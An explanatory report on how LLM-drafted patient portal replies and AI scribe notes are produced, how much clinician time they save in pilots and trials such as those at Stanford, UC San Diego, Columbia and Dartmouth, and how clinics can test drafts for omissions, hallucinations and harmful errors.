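# Safety and Equity Risks of AI Drafts of Patient Messages and Clinical Notes

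## How AI drafts of messages and notes are made and used

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Hospitals and clinics use them to draft clinical notes and replies to patients' messages. When a patient sends a question through a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients also read their records, an LLM can draft a reply before any clinician opens the message. For notes, an AI scribe records the conversation during a visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, an account of what the patient and doctor said, found and decided. Both kinds of draft appear in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a clinic uses to keep patient records and handle messages. A clinician then reads and corrects the draft before sending the reply or signing the note, a step known as clinician review.

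An omission is a clinically relevant fact missing from an AI draft. For example, a doctor listens to the artery in a patient's neck and hears nothing abnormal but does not say so aloud, so the AI scribe's note lacks the finding. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the message, record or conversation supports, such as a planned referral to a neurologist that the doctor never mentioned. Both examples adapt clinicians' accounts in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests and overlook evidence against it. For example, a doctor who has signed forty accurate notes may only glance at the next one and sign it with the invented referral still in it.

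### Why clinics wanted the tools

Patients write to their clinics far more than they used to. In June 2026 researchers at NYU Langone Health published in JAMA the largest study so far of communications in the software of Epic, the biggest American EHR vendor, covering more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. Messages per patient rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 a year, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). Because this is a rate per patient, the growth in Epic's active patients from 94 million to 140 million does not explain it. Office visits rose 17% in the same period and telephone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to clinics' existing work. Of the least socially vulnerable quarter of patients, 36.7% sent messages, compared with 25.2% of the most vulnerable quarter.

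*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts a clinician's load at up to 20 messages and 50 minutes in the inbox a day, with 37% of it outside working hours. The link between inbox work and burnout is reasonably well documented. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 366 studies, reports that burnout is associated with the volume of messages, while their emotional tone seems to matter little. One study in the review, of more than 1,700 physicians, linked patients' requests for medical advice to more after-hours work. The link with burnout is a correlation, however, and a clinic with an overflowing inbox may also be short of staff.

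Physicians complained about writing notes before they complained about answering patient messages. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that EHRs had turned physicians into "overworked data scribes". Health systems now see AI scribes partly as a way to recruit and keep doctors. Early pilots of draft replies to patients, however, found that the drafts saved little or no time.

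### The start in 2023

Within a month of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, a team based largely at the University of California San Diego had put patients' questions to it. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions for free. They entered each question into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing which was which. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

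People have widely cited these numbers to support more than the study's design allows. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and raters may have mistaken length for warmth. Their preference for the chatbot dropped to 62.0% against the longest physician answers. The raters were coauthors, and nobody checked the answers separately for accuracy or fabrication. Above all, the physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a forum, whereas a portal reply usually depends on the patient's medicines, results and history, none of which ChatGPT had.

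The basic finding has held up, though the evidence still comes from Reddit. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* describes a replication with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic. They gave higher empathy scores to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who had written them. Newer models do well too. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, more than 90% of assessors' ratings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in nine of ten areas of quality. For the physicians' Reddit replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine of the ten areas.

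The forum results reached Epic before they were published. Christopher Longhurst, a coauthor and the chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, recalls in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft’s AI integration* that he shared them with one of Epic's leaders, and that his health system then joined Epic's pilot. Microsoft (2023) and Epic announced the project on 17 April, eleven days before the paper appeared. Epic would build Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models into its EHR, and UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care would be among the first to use it to draft replies. According to a footnote in the announcement, the Microsoft service was not a medical device or a substitute for a clinician's judgment, and users were responsible for regulatory compliance.

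### One portal message, step by step

Suppose a patient sends a message saying that her new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy and asking what last week's blood test showed. The pilot sites have published very similar descriptions of what happens next.

The software first checks whether a message is eligible for a draft. At Stanford, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or were sent by a proxy on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, 25% had no draft: 20% because of these exclusions and 5% because of technical limits, such as too little computing capacity.

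Next, a small, cheap model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the pilots) assigned each message to one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The patient's message belongs in two. The category determines which instructions and data the larger model receives, so sorting her message under "results" could produce a draft with little or nothing about her dizziness.

The EHR then assembles the prompt, the text from which the LLM works. It contains the instructions for that category, the patient's message and selected parts of the record. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes templates used at UW Health, with commands that fetched items such as medicines, allergies and laboratory results. The most recent clinical note was also added. Many omissions start at this step because the LLM cannot use what the template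 does not fetch, such as a kidney specialist's letter from last year or a note from two visits ago that might explain the dizziness. Errors in the record also enter the prompt, so if the medication list still shows a drug she stopped in spring, the draft may advise her about it.

Hospitals have some control over this step. At the University Medical Center in Groningen, in the Netherlands, clinicians and engineers went through three to six versions of a prompt, testing each on at least 20 old messages per category. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that the Dutch for "hearing loss" came out as "no ears" in an early round, which the team fixed by changing the prompt. The hospital then used the same four prompts for all 14 specialties in the study.

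GPT-4 wrote the drafts in these pilots, usually quickly. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts at UC San Diego took 55 seconds on average on one day in January 2024. If no draft was ready after four minutes, the physician received the message without one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Epic had fixed it at 1 for UW Health, which allows noticeable variation between drafts of the same reply, while the Groningen system ran at 0 to make drafts reproducible. Two hospitals with nominally the same product may therefore get different drafts, and one hospital's test results are only a rough guide to another's.

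Most invented content enters at this point, and it can look like ordinary courtesy. One San Diego draft, written in the physician's voice, included the line "I can write a new prescription for that dosage" and a promise to add a vaccination to the patient's chart, though no physician had decided to do either. The physician kept the pleasantries, asked the patient about side effects at that dose, and moved the chart update to the next visit. Another draft suggested an x-ray or physical therapy for a sore elbow, which Tai-Seale and colleagues judged to be clinical advice outside the tool's scope. The physician instead wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first.

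The clinician sees the patient's message and the draft together, with one button to start with the draft and another to start a blank reply. In the first pilots, clinicians usually started with a blank reply. Clinicians at Stanford used 20% of the available drafts on average, and those at UW Health used 17.5%. In Groningen, in 2024, clinicians started with the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those cases less than a tenth of the draft's wording matched what they sent. Editing protects the patient only from errors the clinician notices. A wrong dose is visible in the draft, but if the draft covers the patient's blood test and omits their dizziness, the clinician has to reread the patient's message to notice.

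### One visit through an AI scribe

The patient typically agrees aloud to the use of an AI scribe, and the doctor sets a phone to record. The scribe can document only what the microphone picks up. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now says her examination findings aloud as she goes, such as hearing no murmur over the carotid artery, so that the scribe can document them. If a patient points and says "it hurts here," the recording doesn't capture where. Some doctors also leave some findings unspoken on purpose. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery at the University of Minnesota, prefers not to voice alarming findings during an uncomfortable examination and records them after the visit, which is kinder to the patient but makes the note depend on the doctor's memory.

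Speech recognition turns the audio into text. It can drop a short word and change the meaning, as when "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". It can also replace an unfamiliar name with a more common one that sounds similar. Background noise, a quiet voice, an accent or two people talking at once make such errors more likely.

The software must also work out who said what, a task called speaker separation or diarization. This matters most when more than two people are in the room. If a daughter says "I take blood thinners" and the software assigns the sentence to her mother, the mother's note will list a drug she has never taken. Every word in the transcript is correct, and the error is hard to spot in the finished note.

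An LLM then turns the transcript into a note with the usual sections for history, examination, assessment and plan. It should leave out small talk but keep a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, even if the patient mentioned it between remarks about the weather. A remark that sounds like chat can be clinically important (a patient who no longer walks to the shop may be short of breath), and if the LLM wrongly leaves it out, the note will lack that fact. The LLM can also fill a gap with what notes usually contain. Many visits end with a plan to follow up in two weeks, so a draft may include a follow-up that nobody arranged.

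The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Wachter doubts how well this works over months of routine use: "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time." Once signed, the note is part of the record. Other people will treat it as fact, and other software will process it as if it were correct. The prompts used to draft replies at Stanford and UW Health included the latest clinical note, so a drug wrongly listed after Monday's visit could appear in Thursday's draft reply, and the record would appear to support it.

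### Current products and the models behind them

Epic's reply tool is called Augmented Response Technology, or ART. WashU IT describes its use at Washington University and the hospital group BJC, where it reports a volume of more than 5 million patient messages a year. Epic also gave the name Art to a broader assistant for clinicians, which it presented in August 2025 together with Emmie, for patients, and Penny, for billing and administration. Advisory Board (2025) describes Art as summarising patients' records and offering diagnostic insights. Art now also drafts plain-language notes to patients about their test results at Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, where clinicians edit the drafts. In October, Epic extended its AI tools beyond text. Its AI agents can now fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' software, according to *Epic launches Connectors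 to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026).

Separate companies sold the first AI scribes. Abridge and Microsoft's Nuance lead the market, and their rivals include Ambience, Suki, Nabla and Heidi Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Epic, an electronic health record vendor, went live with its own scribe, AI Charting, in early 2026. Around that time, experts cited by KFF Health News estimated that a third of providers had access to an AI scribe, and that large health systems had readier access than small practices and rural hospitals.

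Vendors disclose little about which models write the drafts. The models named in the pilots were GPT-3.5 Turbo for sorting and GPT-4 for drafting. Snider (2026), in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, reports that one health system moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in August 2024, a month before it switched the reply tool on. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* page mentions "state-of-the-art" language models and gives GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, as its one example. For AI Charting, Particle.news' *Epic Launches 'Healthcare Intelligence' With AI Agents and Microsoft-Powered Charting* names Microsoft's Dragon technology but no language model. Of the 35 studies of AI-drafted replies that Guo and colleagues found, most used simulated or de-identified messages, and the live pilots ran mainly in Epic, often with GPT-4. A health system that buys the tool today is probably getting a different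 model from the ones studied, even if the product name is the same. It has to ask the vendor which model it will get and whether it will be told when that model changes.

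## Judging whether drafts save clinicians time and effort

Health systems buy these tools mainly to save clinicians time, so they have to weigh the time saved against errors, extra checking and privacy risks. Researchers measure this benefit in several ways, and the results often conflict. Turnaround is how long a patient waits for a reply. It can fall by hours without saving the clinician any time, because the message may sit unopened for much of the wait. Handling time is how long a clinician spends reading and answering, which researchers estimate from the EHR's log of clicks. Surveys ask clinicians how burdened or exhausted they feel, and their answers can improve even when the work takes just as long.

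### Early pilots of draft replies

Garcia and colleagues compared the reply times of 162 clinicians during Stanford's five-week pilot in the summer of 2023 with their times in an earlier five-week period. Clinicians took 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, the average score for task load (how demanding the work feels) fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

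The drafts alone can hardly explain a fall that large. Clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each over the five weeks, or fewer than two a week. Some may have taken ideas from drafts they did not click on. But the pilot had no comparison group, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and hope that a new tool will help can lift people's mood for a while. The average rate of use was 20%, but it varied widely by job. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of the drafts available to them, while physicians and advanced practice practitioners in the same clinics used 15%.

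The San Diego pilot had a stronger design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before replying, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 17% decrease to a 6% increase. The researchers had designed the study to detect a 20% decrease, and the results make one that large unlikely. Physicians spent about five more seconds reading per message, so one who answers 20 messages a day would spend less than two extra minutes reading.

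Later pilots found small savings that varied by who used the drafts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3. A health system that adopts drafts to relieve its doctors may therefore find that they mostly help the staff who handle messages before the doctors see them. That is still useful if those staff are overworked too.

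A study at New York University shows how easily unused drafts can cancel such gains. According to NYU Stern, the university's business school, providers started with the draft in 19.4% of cases, with a median response time of 331 seconds, compared with 355 when they wrote from scratch. Saving 24 seconds on a fifth of replies averages roughly 5 seconds across all replies for which the software offered a draft. A provider who spends 6 seconds reading and rejecting each unused draft loses that saving. The researchers could not tell for certain whether providers read the drafts they did not use, but estimated that reading one added 135% to the time spent on the message, TechTarget reports.

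The NYU software also drafted replies to messages that needed none. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that 80% of messages received no response, although the software had drafted one for each of them. Changes to the prompt raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single style is unlikely to suit both.

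### Columbia's two opposite results

Columbia University Irving Medical Center switched on Epic's reply tool across the organisation in December 2024. In a JAMA Network Open study, researchers analysed 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports their finding that turnaround was 8.6% longer once the tool was available, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

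Both results can be true if clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages. Suppose a clinic answers 100 messages, of which 20 are easy, such as a question about a normal test result. Clinicians answer the easy ones sooner than the rest, with or without AI. After the clinic introduces AI drafts, they use them for those 20 and write the other 80 replies themselves. The numbers below are invented.

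| Messages | Number | Turnaround before launch | Turnaround after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered with a draft after launch | 20 | 7.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Harder, answered without a draft | 80 | 10.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| All messages | 100 | 9.4 hours | 10.2 hours |

Turnaround across the clinic has risen by about 9%. Every kind of message now takes longer to answer than it did before, and the drafts have not sped up any of them. Replies written from a draft go out 30% sooner than other replies (7.6 hours against 10.9) only because of which messages clinicians chose to answer with a draft.

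These two figures are not enough to determine how much of Columbia's result arose in this way. Drafts may really speed up some replies, while reading unwanted drafts slows others. Turnaround may also have slowed for other reasons. The months after the launch fell in winter and spring, with holidays and respiratory infections, and the number of patient messages has been growing for years. Adjusting statistically for message type helps only to the extent that the record captures what made a message easy.

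A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing all clinicians who were offered drafts, including those who didn't use them, with all who were not. A small trial in San Diego did this and found no clear saving in writing time. Buyers should therefore be wary of a vendor's figure for "replies written with our drafts". To predict what will happen after a launch, they need the figure for all replies, including those for which clinicians ignored the draft.

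Drafts did not clearly reduce after-hours work at Columbia either. The share of replies that clinicians sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points overall, which could be chance. Using a draft was associated with a share 3.67 points lower when patients asked about test results during the day, and 4.52 points higher when patients wrote outside working hours. Yesil suggests that a draft makes it easier to answer quickly from home, which patients may welcome but which requires doctors to work in the evening. This explanation is plausible, though the after-hours results also changed with the researchers' definition of working hours.

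### Which edits take the time

Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians changed AI-drafted messages and how long the changes took. Xi (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total. For example, if a physician spent three minutes on each of ten explanations of test results and one minute on each of sixty corrections to appointments, the explanations would take half an hour and the corrections an hour.

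Scheduling is probably the easier of the two to fix, because a hospital can add its booking rules to the prompt or let the software fetch the patient's next appointment. Physicians in the San Diego pilot had already complained that drafts recommended appointments too readily. Booking rules won't shorten the work of explaining what a borderline kidney test means for a particular patient, because that takes clinical judgment.

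### Dartmouth's measure of editing

A hospital can also estimate how much editing drafts will need before showing them to clinicians. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages and counted what a clinician would have to delete or add. They measured precision, the share of the draft that can stay, and recall, the share of the needed reply that the draft already contains. A small LLM trained for the task matched drafts to replies sentence by sentence and agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time.

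Take the patient from the previous section, whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy and who wants to know about last week's blood test. Her clinician would send four sentences:

- Your blood test was normal.
- Do you get dizzy when you stand up?
- What are your blood pressure readings at home?
- Call us the same day if you faint.

The draft has six sentences. It includes the normal blood test and the advice to call after fainting. It also expresses sympathy, explains that dizziness is a common side effect, tells her to drink more water and suggests an appointment. Two of the draft's six sentences can stay, so precision is 2/6, or 0.33. The draft contains two of the four sentences the clinician needs, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The measure combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

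2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.40

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as the expected reduction in editing, here 40%. That reduction is relative to a draft with no sentences the clinician can use. She would have to delete all six sentences of such a draft and write four, making ten changes. With this draft, she deletes four sentences and writes two, making six changes, which is 40% fewer. But a clinician who starts with a blank reply only has to write four sentences. Compared with a blank reply, the draft saves her from writing two sentences but requires her to delete four.

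Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, so the draft may still save the clinician time. But the score doesn't include the work of reading and checking the draft. For example, she has to open the test result before she can leave "your blood test was normal" in the message.

The best score in the study was 0.26, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about medication and backup plans. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. If a reply needed seven sentences, this would correspond to a draft of about fifteen, from which the clinician would keep three and delete twelve, then write the four that were missing. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Timothy Burdick, a coauthor of the study, guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for the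 benefit to be substantial. He also says physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

A good draft can still score low, because clinicians reply differently to the same message. Some, for instance, like to say what the patient should do if things get worse, while others think this burdens patients more than it helps them. The researchers collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. The average score was 0.24. By this measure, the best LLM drafts matched a clinician's own reply about as well as a colleague's reply did.

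The lack of questions in the drafts is more worrying. Of the clinicians' replies, 36% included a question about symptoms and 30% a question about medication, compared with 2% and 5% of drafts by LLMs without special instructions or training. Of these drafts, 89% offered a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies. Where a clinician would ask the dizzy patient whether she gets dizzy when she stands up, such a draft is more likely to explain dizziness and suggest what to do. If the clinician sends it, the question may only come up in another message a few days later, or nobody may ask it.

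Adding the eight themes to the prompt raised the share of drafts with a symptom question to 26% and the share with a medication question to 13%. Further training on examples of better and worse replies raised these shares to 29% and 20%. A hospital can therefore fix part of the problem by changing the prompt alone.

These percentages come from three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers: Llama 3 8B, Aloe 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but only on partly synthetic messages, because they kept real patients' messages on a secure server. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well ask more questions. Even as these scores go out of date, a hospital that keeps its old messages and its clinicians' replies can run the same comparison on whatever model its vendor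 now supplies. It would still have to time clinicians at work, which the Dartmouth study did not do because its hospital network does not yet use LLMs for live messages.

### Time saved by AI scribes

The evidence for AI scribes is better, partly because researchers have run several randomised trials. The clearest saving comes from a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the tool but starts on a different, randomly chosen date, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) for every 8 hours of patient time. The scribe drafted 38% of the 71,487 notes in the study period. Exhaustion and disengagement fell modestly, but the improvement in professional fulfilment did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

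Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual note-writing in outpatient visits. According to Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (2026), the effect on time was mixed and some measures of burnout improved, but both scribes made clinically significant errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a narrative review, reports that note time fell by about 9.5% in a randomised trial at an academic centre, probably the one by Lukac and colleagues. This would save about 11 minutes a day for a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes. The review also describes a crossover trial of two scribes in which both note time and burnout fell.

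In a small randomised trial in paediatrics, clinicians liked the AI scribe and reported less burnout, but their note time and after-hours work did not change significantly. One participant stopped using it because they found it ineffective. In a separate six-month paediatric pilot, clinicians used the scribe in 69.5% of visits and spent 2.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment. A small trial can easily miss a real saving of that size, so the two results may not conflict.

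These savings are modest for a tool that writes the whole first draft, probably because clinicians have to edit it. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Few studies of scribes measure editing. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by the same 116 clinicians with and without AI in a network of emergency departments, and found no difference in editing time. Clinicians finished 94.0% of AI-assisted notes within 72 hours and 90.7% of the others. Patients also more often gave the top score for listening after visits with the scribe (82.0% against 76.6%), a benefit that click logs don't measure.

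The emergency study presents this comparison as the most direct evidence that the tool itself made the difference, because each clinician served as their own control. This controls for differences between clinicians, but they presumably still chose when to turn the scribe on. If they preferred to use it with calm patients who could tell a clear story, those visits might have produced prompt notes and good scores even without it. The same problem arises with Columbia's easy messages.

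Longer notes may offset some of the time saved by AI drafts. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a quality improvement study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on documentation but their notes grew longer. The next doctor to open the record has more to read, and studies that time only the person who signs the note do not measure that extra reading time.

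Figures for after-hours work vary widely, and some of the most quoted ones are maximums. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that work in the EHR outside clinic hours fell by up to 16.6% and the time taken to complete a patient's chart by up to 39%. A hospital should expect a smaller average reduction. Advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians, which could help a health system that cannot afford a licence for everyone decide who gets one.

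Studies of AI scribes find improvements in burnout more consistently than savings in time. The largest drop that the narrative review reports in detail was from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians, in a quality improvement project across several health systems. The project had no control group, and the review rightly gives it less weight than the trials. Even in the trials, clinicians know whether they have a scribe and rate their own exhaustion, so their expectations could affect the results. Still, several randomised trials also found improvements in burnout, and doctors who no longer type through a visit may be less tired even if they finish at the same hour.

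It is less certain whether scribes pay for themselves. In the small paediatric trial, clinicians' work relative value units, the measure of billable work used to set payment for US doctors, did not change significantly. Even the 22 minutes a day saved in the stepped-wedge trial would be hard to turn into income. For a doctor who sees 18 patients in a day, that is little more than a minute per patient, too short a gap to fit in another appointment. The clinic could shorten every appointment slightly and add one visit at the end of the day, but then the doctor would go home no earlier.

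## Testing draft replies to patients for errors

A clinic can test draft replies before any patient receives one. It runs the tool on patient messages that staff have already answered, and clinicians judge the drafts without sending them. The test should use the same model, prompt and record access that the clinic will use after launch, because changing any of these can change the drafts.

### Choosing the messages

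Urgent messages are rare, but a bad reply to one can do the most damage. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* reports urgent medical questions in 3 of 70 messages, such as those about suicidal thoughts or blood pressure far out of control. At that rate, a random sample of 50 messages would contain about two urgent ones, and one such sample in nine would contain none. A clinic therefore needs a separate set of urgent messages as well as a random sample to learn how the drafts perform on an ordinary day.

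Clinicians disagree about which messages are urgent. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, knew of no accepted urgency scale outside emergency medicine, so they wrote one with clinicians. It has six levels, from needing emergency attention to needing no medical attention. An LLM then gave each old message a level based on the clinician's reply. For instance, a message went into the top level if the clinician had sent the patient to the emergency department. A clinic can search its old replies in the same way, but it will find only the emergencies its staff recognised. It may find some that they missed by looking for patients who went to an emergency department within a few days of writing.

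When an LLM drafts replies to old messages, the patient's record also shows what happened afterward. If a patient asked about a lump in January and the record now includes February's biopsy result, the LLM may write a better draft than it could have in January. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) reported this problem at the Mayo Clinic. They had instructed the LLMs to use only information from before the date of the message, but one draft included information added later. They suggest saving a copy of the record when each message arrives.

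### Deciding what counts as an error

Reviewers need a list of error types before they start, because otherwise one who cares about warnings and another who cares about doses will count different things. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, defines seven types in advance, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, contradictions, and language that is too complex or too vague. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) provides a more detailed set of error codes for replies to patients. A clinic would also want to count drafts that get the urgency wrong and drafts that promise actions no clinician has decided to take.

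The patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy might have a blood test showing very low sodium, which some blood pressure tablets can cause. A draft that calls the result normal and suggests drinking more water makes a factual error, misses an urgent problem and gives advice that could lower her sodium further. Another draft might get all of this right but sound a little cold. If reviewers give each draft only one overall score, the clinic can't tell from a low score whether the draft is dangerous or just unfriendly.

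Reviewers should grade separately how likely the unedited draft is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For example, a draft that omits a rare side effect is unlikely to hurt anyone but could hurt someone badly. A confusing appointment time is likely to cause problems, though rarely serious ones.

At least two clinicians should rate each draft independently, with the patient's record open and without knowing who or what wrote it. If the clinic mixes in replies its staff sent, it also learns how often those contain errors.

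### The 2023 study of cancer questions

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures on harm, from a 2023 test of GPT-4 drafts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 also wrote the 100 patient questions, each with a short invented medical record, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 questions without a draft. Each then edited drafts for 26 other questions into replies fit to send and filled in a survey about every draft. The researchers did not tell them where the drafts came from.

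The physicians considered the draft acceptable without edits 58.3% of the time. They saw a risk of severe harm 7.1% of the time (11 ratings) and a risk of death 0.6% of the time (one rating). These are percentages of ratings, although Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, described them in its press release as percentages of responses. Six physicians each rated 26 drafts, producing 156 ratings of 100 drafts, with 56 drafts rated twice and 44 once. The 12 ratings of severe harm or death therefore concern between six and 12 drafts, depending on how often two physicians saw such a risk in the same draft.

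An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), includes the survey questions. One asked how bad the harm would be if the draft did cause harm, so a physician could choose "severe harm" or "death" for a draft that was very unlikely to hurt anyone. When asked how likely harm was, the physicians answered "low" in 128 of the 156 ratings (82%) and "medium" or "high" in the other 28. The physicians therefore found a small but worrying number of drafts in which a mistake could be serious, but the study does not show that 7% of unedited drafts would seriously harm a patient.

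The edited replies resembled the drafts. The edited replies averaged 160 words and the drafts 169, while replies that physicians wrote alone averaged 34. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content into ten categories, such as self-care advice and instructions to come in urgently. They could not distinguish the edited replies from the drafts by this measure, but both differed clearly from what physicians wrote alone. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the physicians' own replies, and less often included instructions to come in or an action the physician would take.

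Physicians also agreed more with each other about what a reply should contain when they had drafts. Average agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More consistent replies could be an improvement, but the physicians may have been adopting GPT-4's judgment in place of their own. In the earlier version's breakdown, agreement on whether to send the patient for urgent care fell from 0.41 to 0.24, though this could be due to chance because few replies recommended urgent care.

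The study's design probably exaggerated the resemblance, because its instructions told physicians to modify the draft, whereas a clinician using Epic can ignore it and start with a blank reply. It is reassuring that the physicians made larger changes to the drafts they considered more harmful. But they knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting, so they may have edited more carefully than they would at work.

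### Tests on real messages

Patients' messages are less tidy than questions written by GPT-4, and often contain several questions or continue an earlier conversation. At Ohio State University, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, evaluated 201 drafts that Epic's tool had written with GPT-3.5 in reply to real primary care messages. Staff had picked the messages for variety and already revised the prompts over four or five rounds. Two physicians assessed the drafts against a standard framework for talking with patients, which covers rapport, gathering information, giving information, next steps and responding to emotion. They found only strengths in 26.4% of drafts, only limitations in 27.4%, and both in 46.3%.

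The drafts did best at being polite and outlining next steps. They did worst at giving information, where 44.3% had a limitation and 21.4% had a strength. The most common limitation was that the draft didn't answer the patient's question. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood. At least one of the two physicians marked the information as wrong in 21 drafts, about a tenth of the total.

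That tenth may be too low for the tool they tested, because the two physicians saw each message and draft without the patient's record. They could not have noticed, for example, a draft that contradicted a recent clinic note. But a current tool may make fewer errors, since GPT-3.5 is many generations old and, for general messages, the hospital gave it little beyond the patient's age, allergies and future appointments.

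The two physician reviewers would still have used at least part of about half the drafts, even though 73% of the drafts had at least one limitation, which is a reason not to treat use as a sign of quality. Six clinicians had tried the drafts in a pilot while staff were revising the prompts, and one of the reviewers had taken part. Two of the six dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool.

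Newer systems do better, at least in one department. Cao and colleagues compared Epic's drafts with drafts from two systems that the Mayo Clinic runs itself, using 51 messages sent to Mayo's radiation oncology department from January to March 2026. In Mayo's systems, one LLM searches the patient's record for relevant facts and another writes the draft. Six clinicians rated the drafts with access to the records but without knowing which system had written each draft.

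| System | Average quality (1 to 5) | Ratings of "no editing needed" |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | about 28% |
| Mayo, with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | about 70% |
| Mayo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | about 70% |

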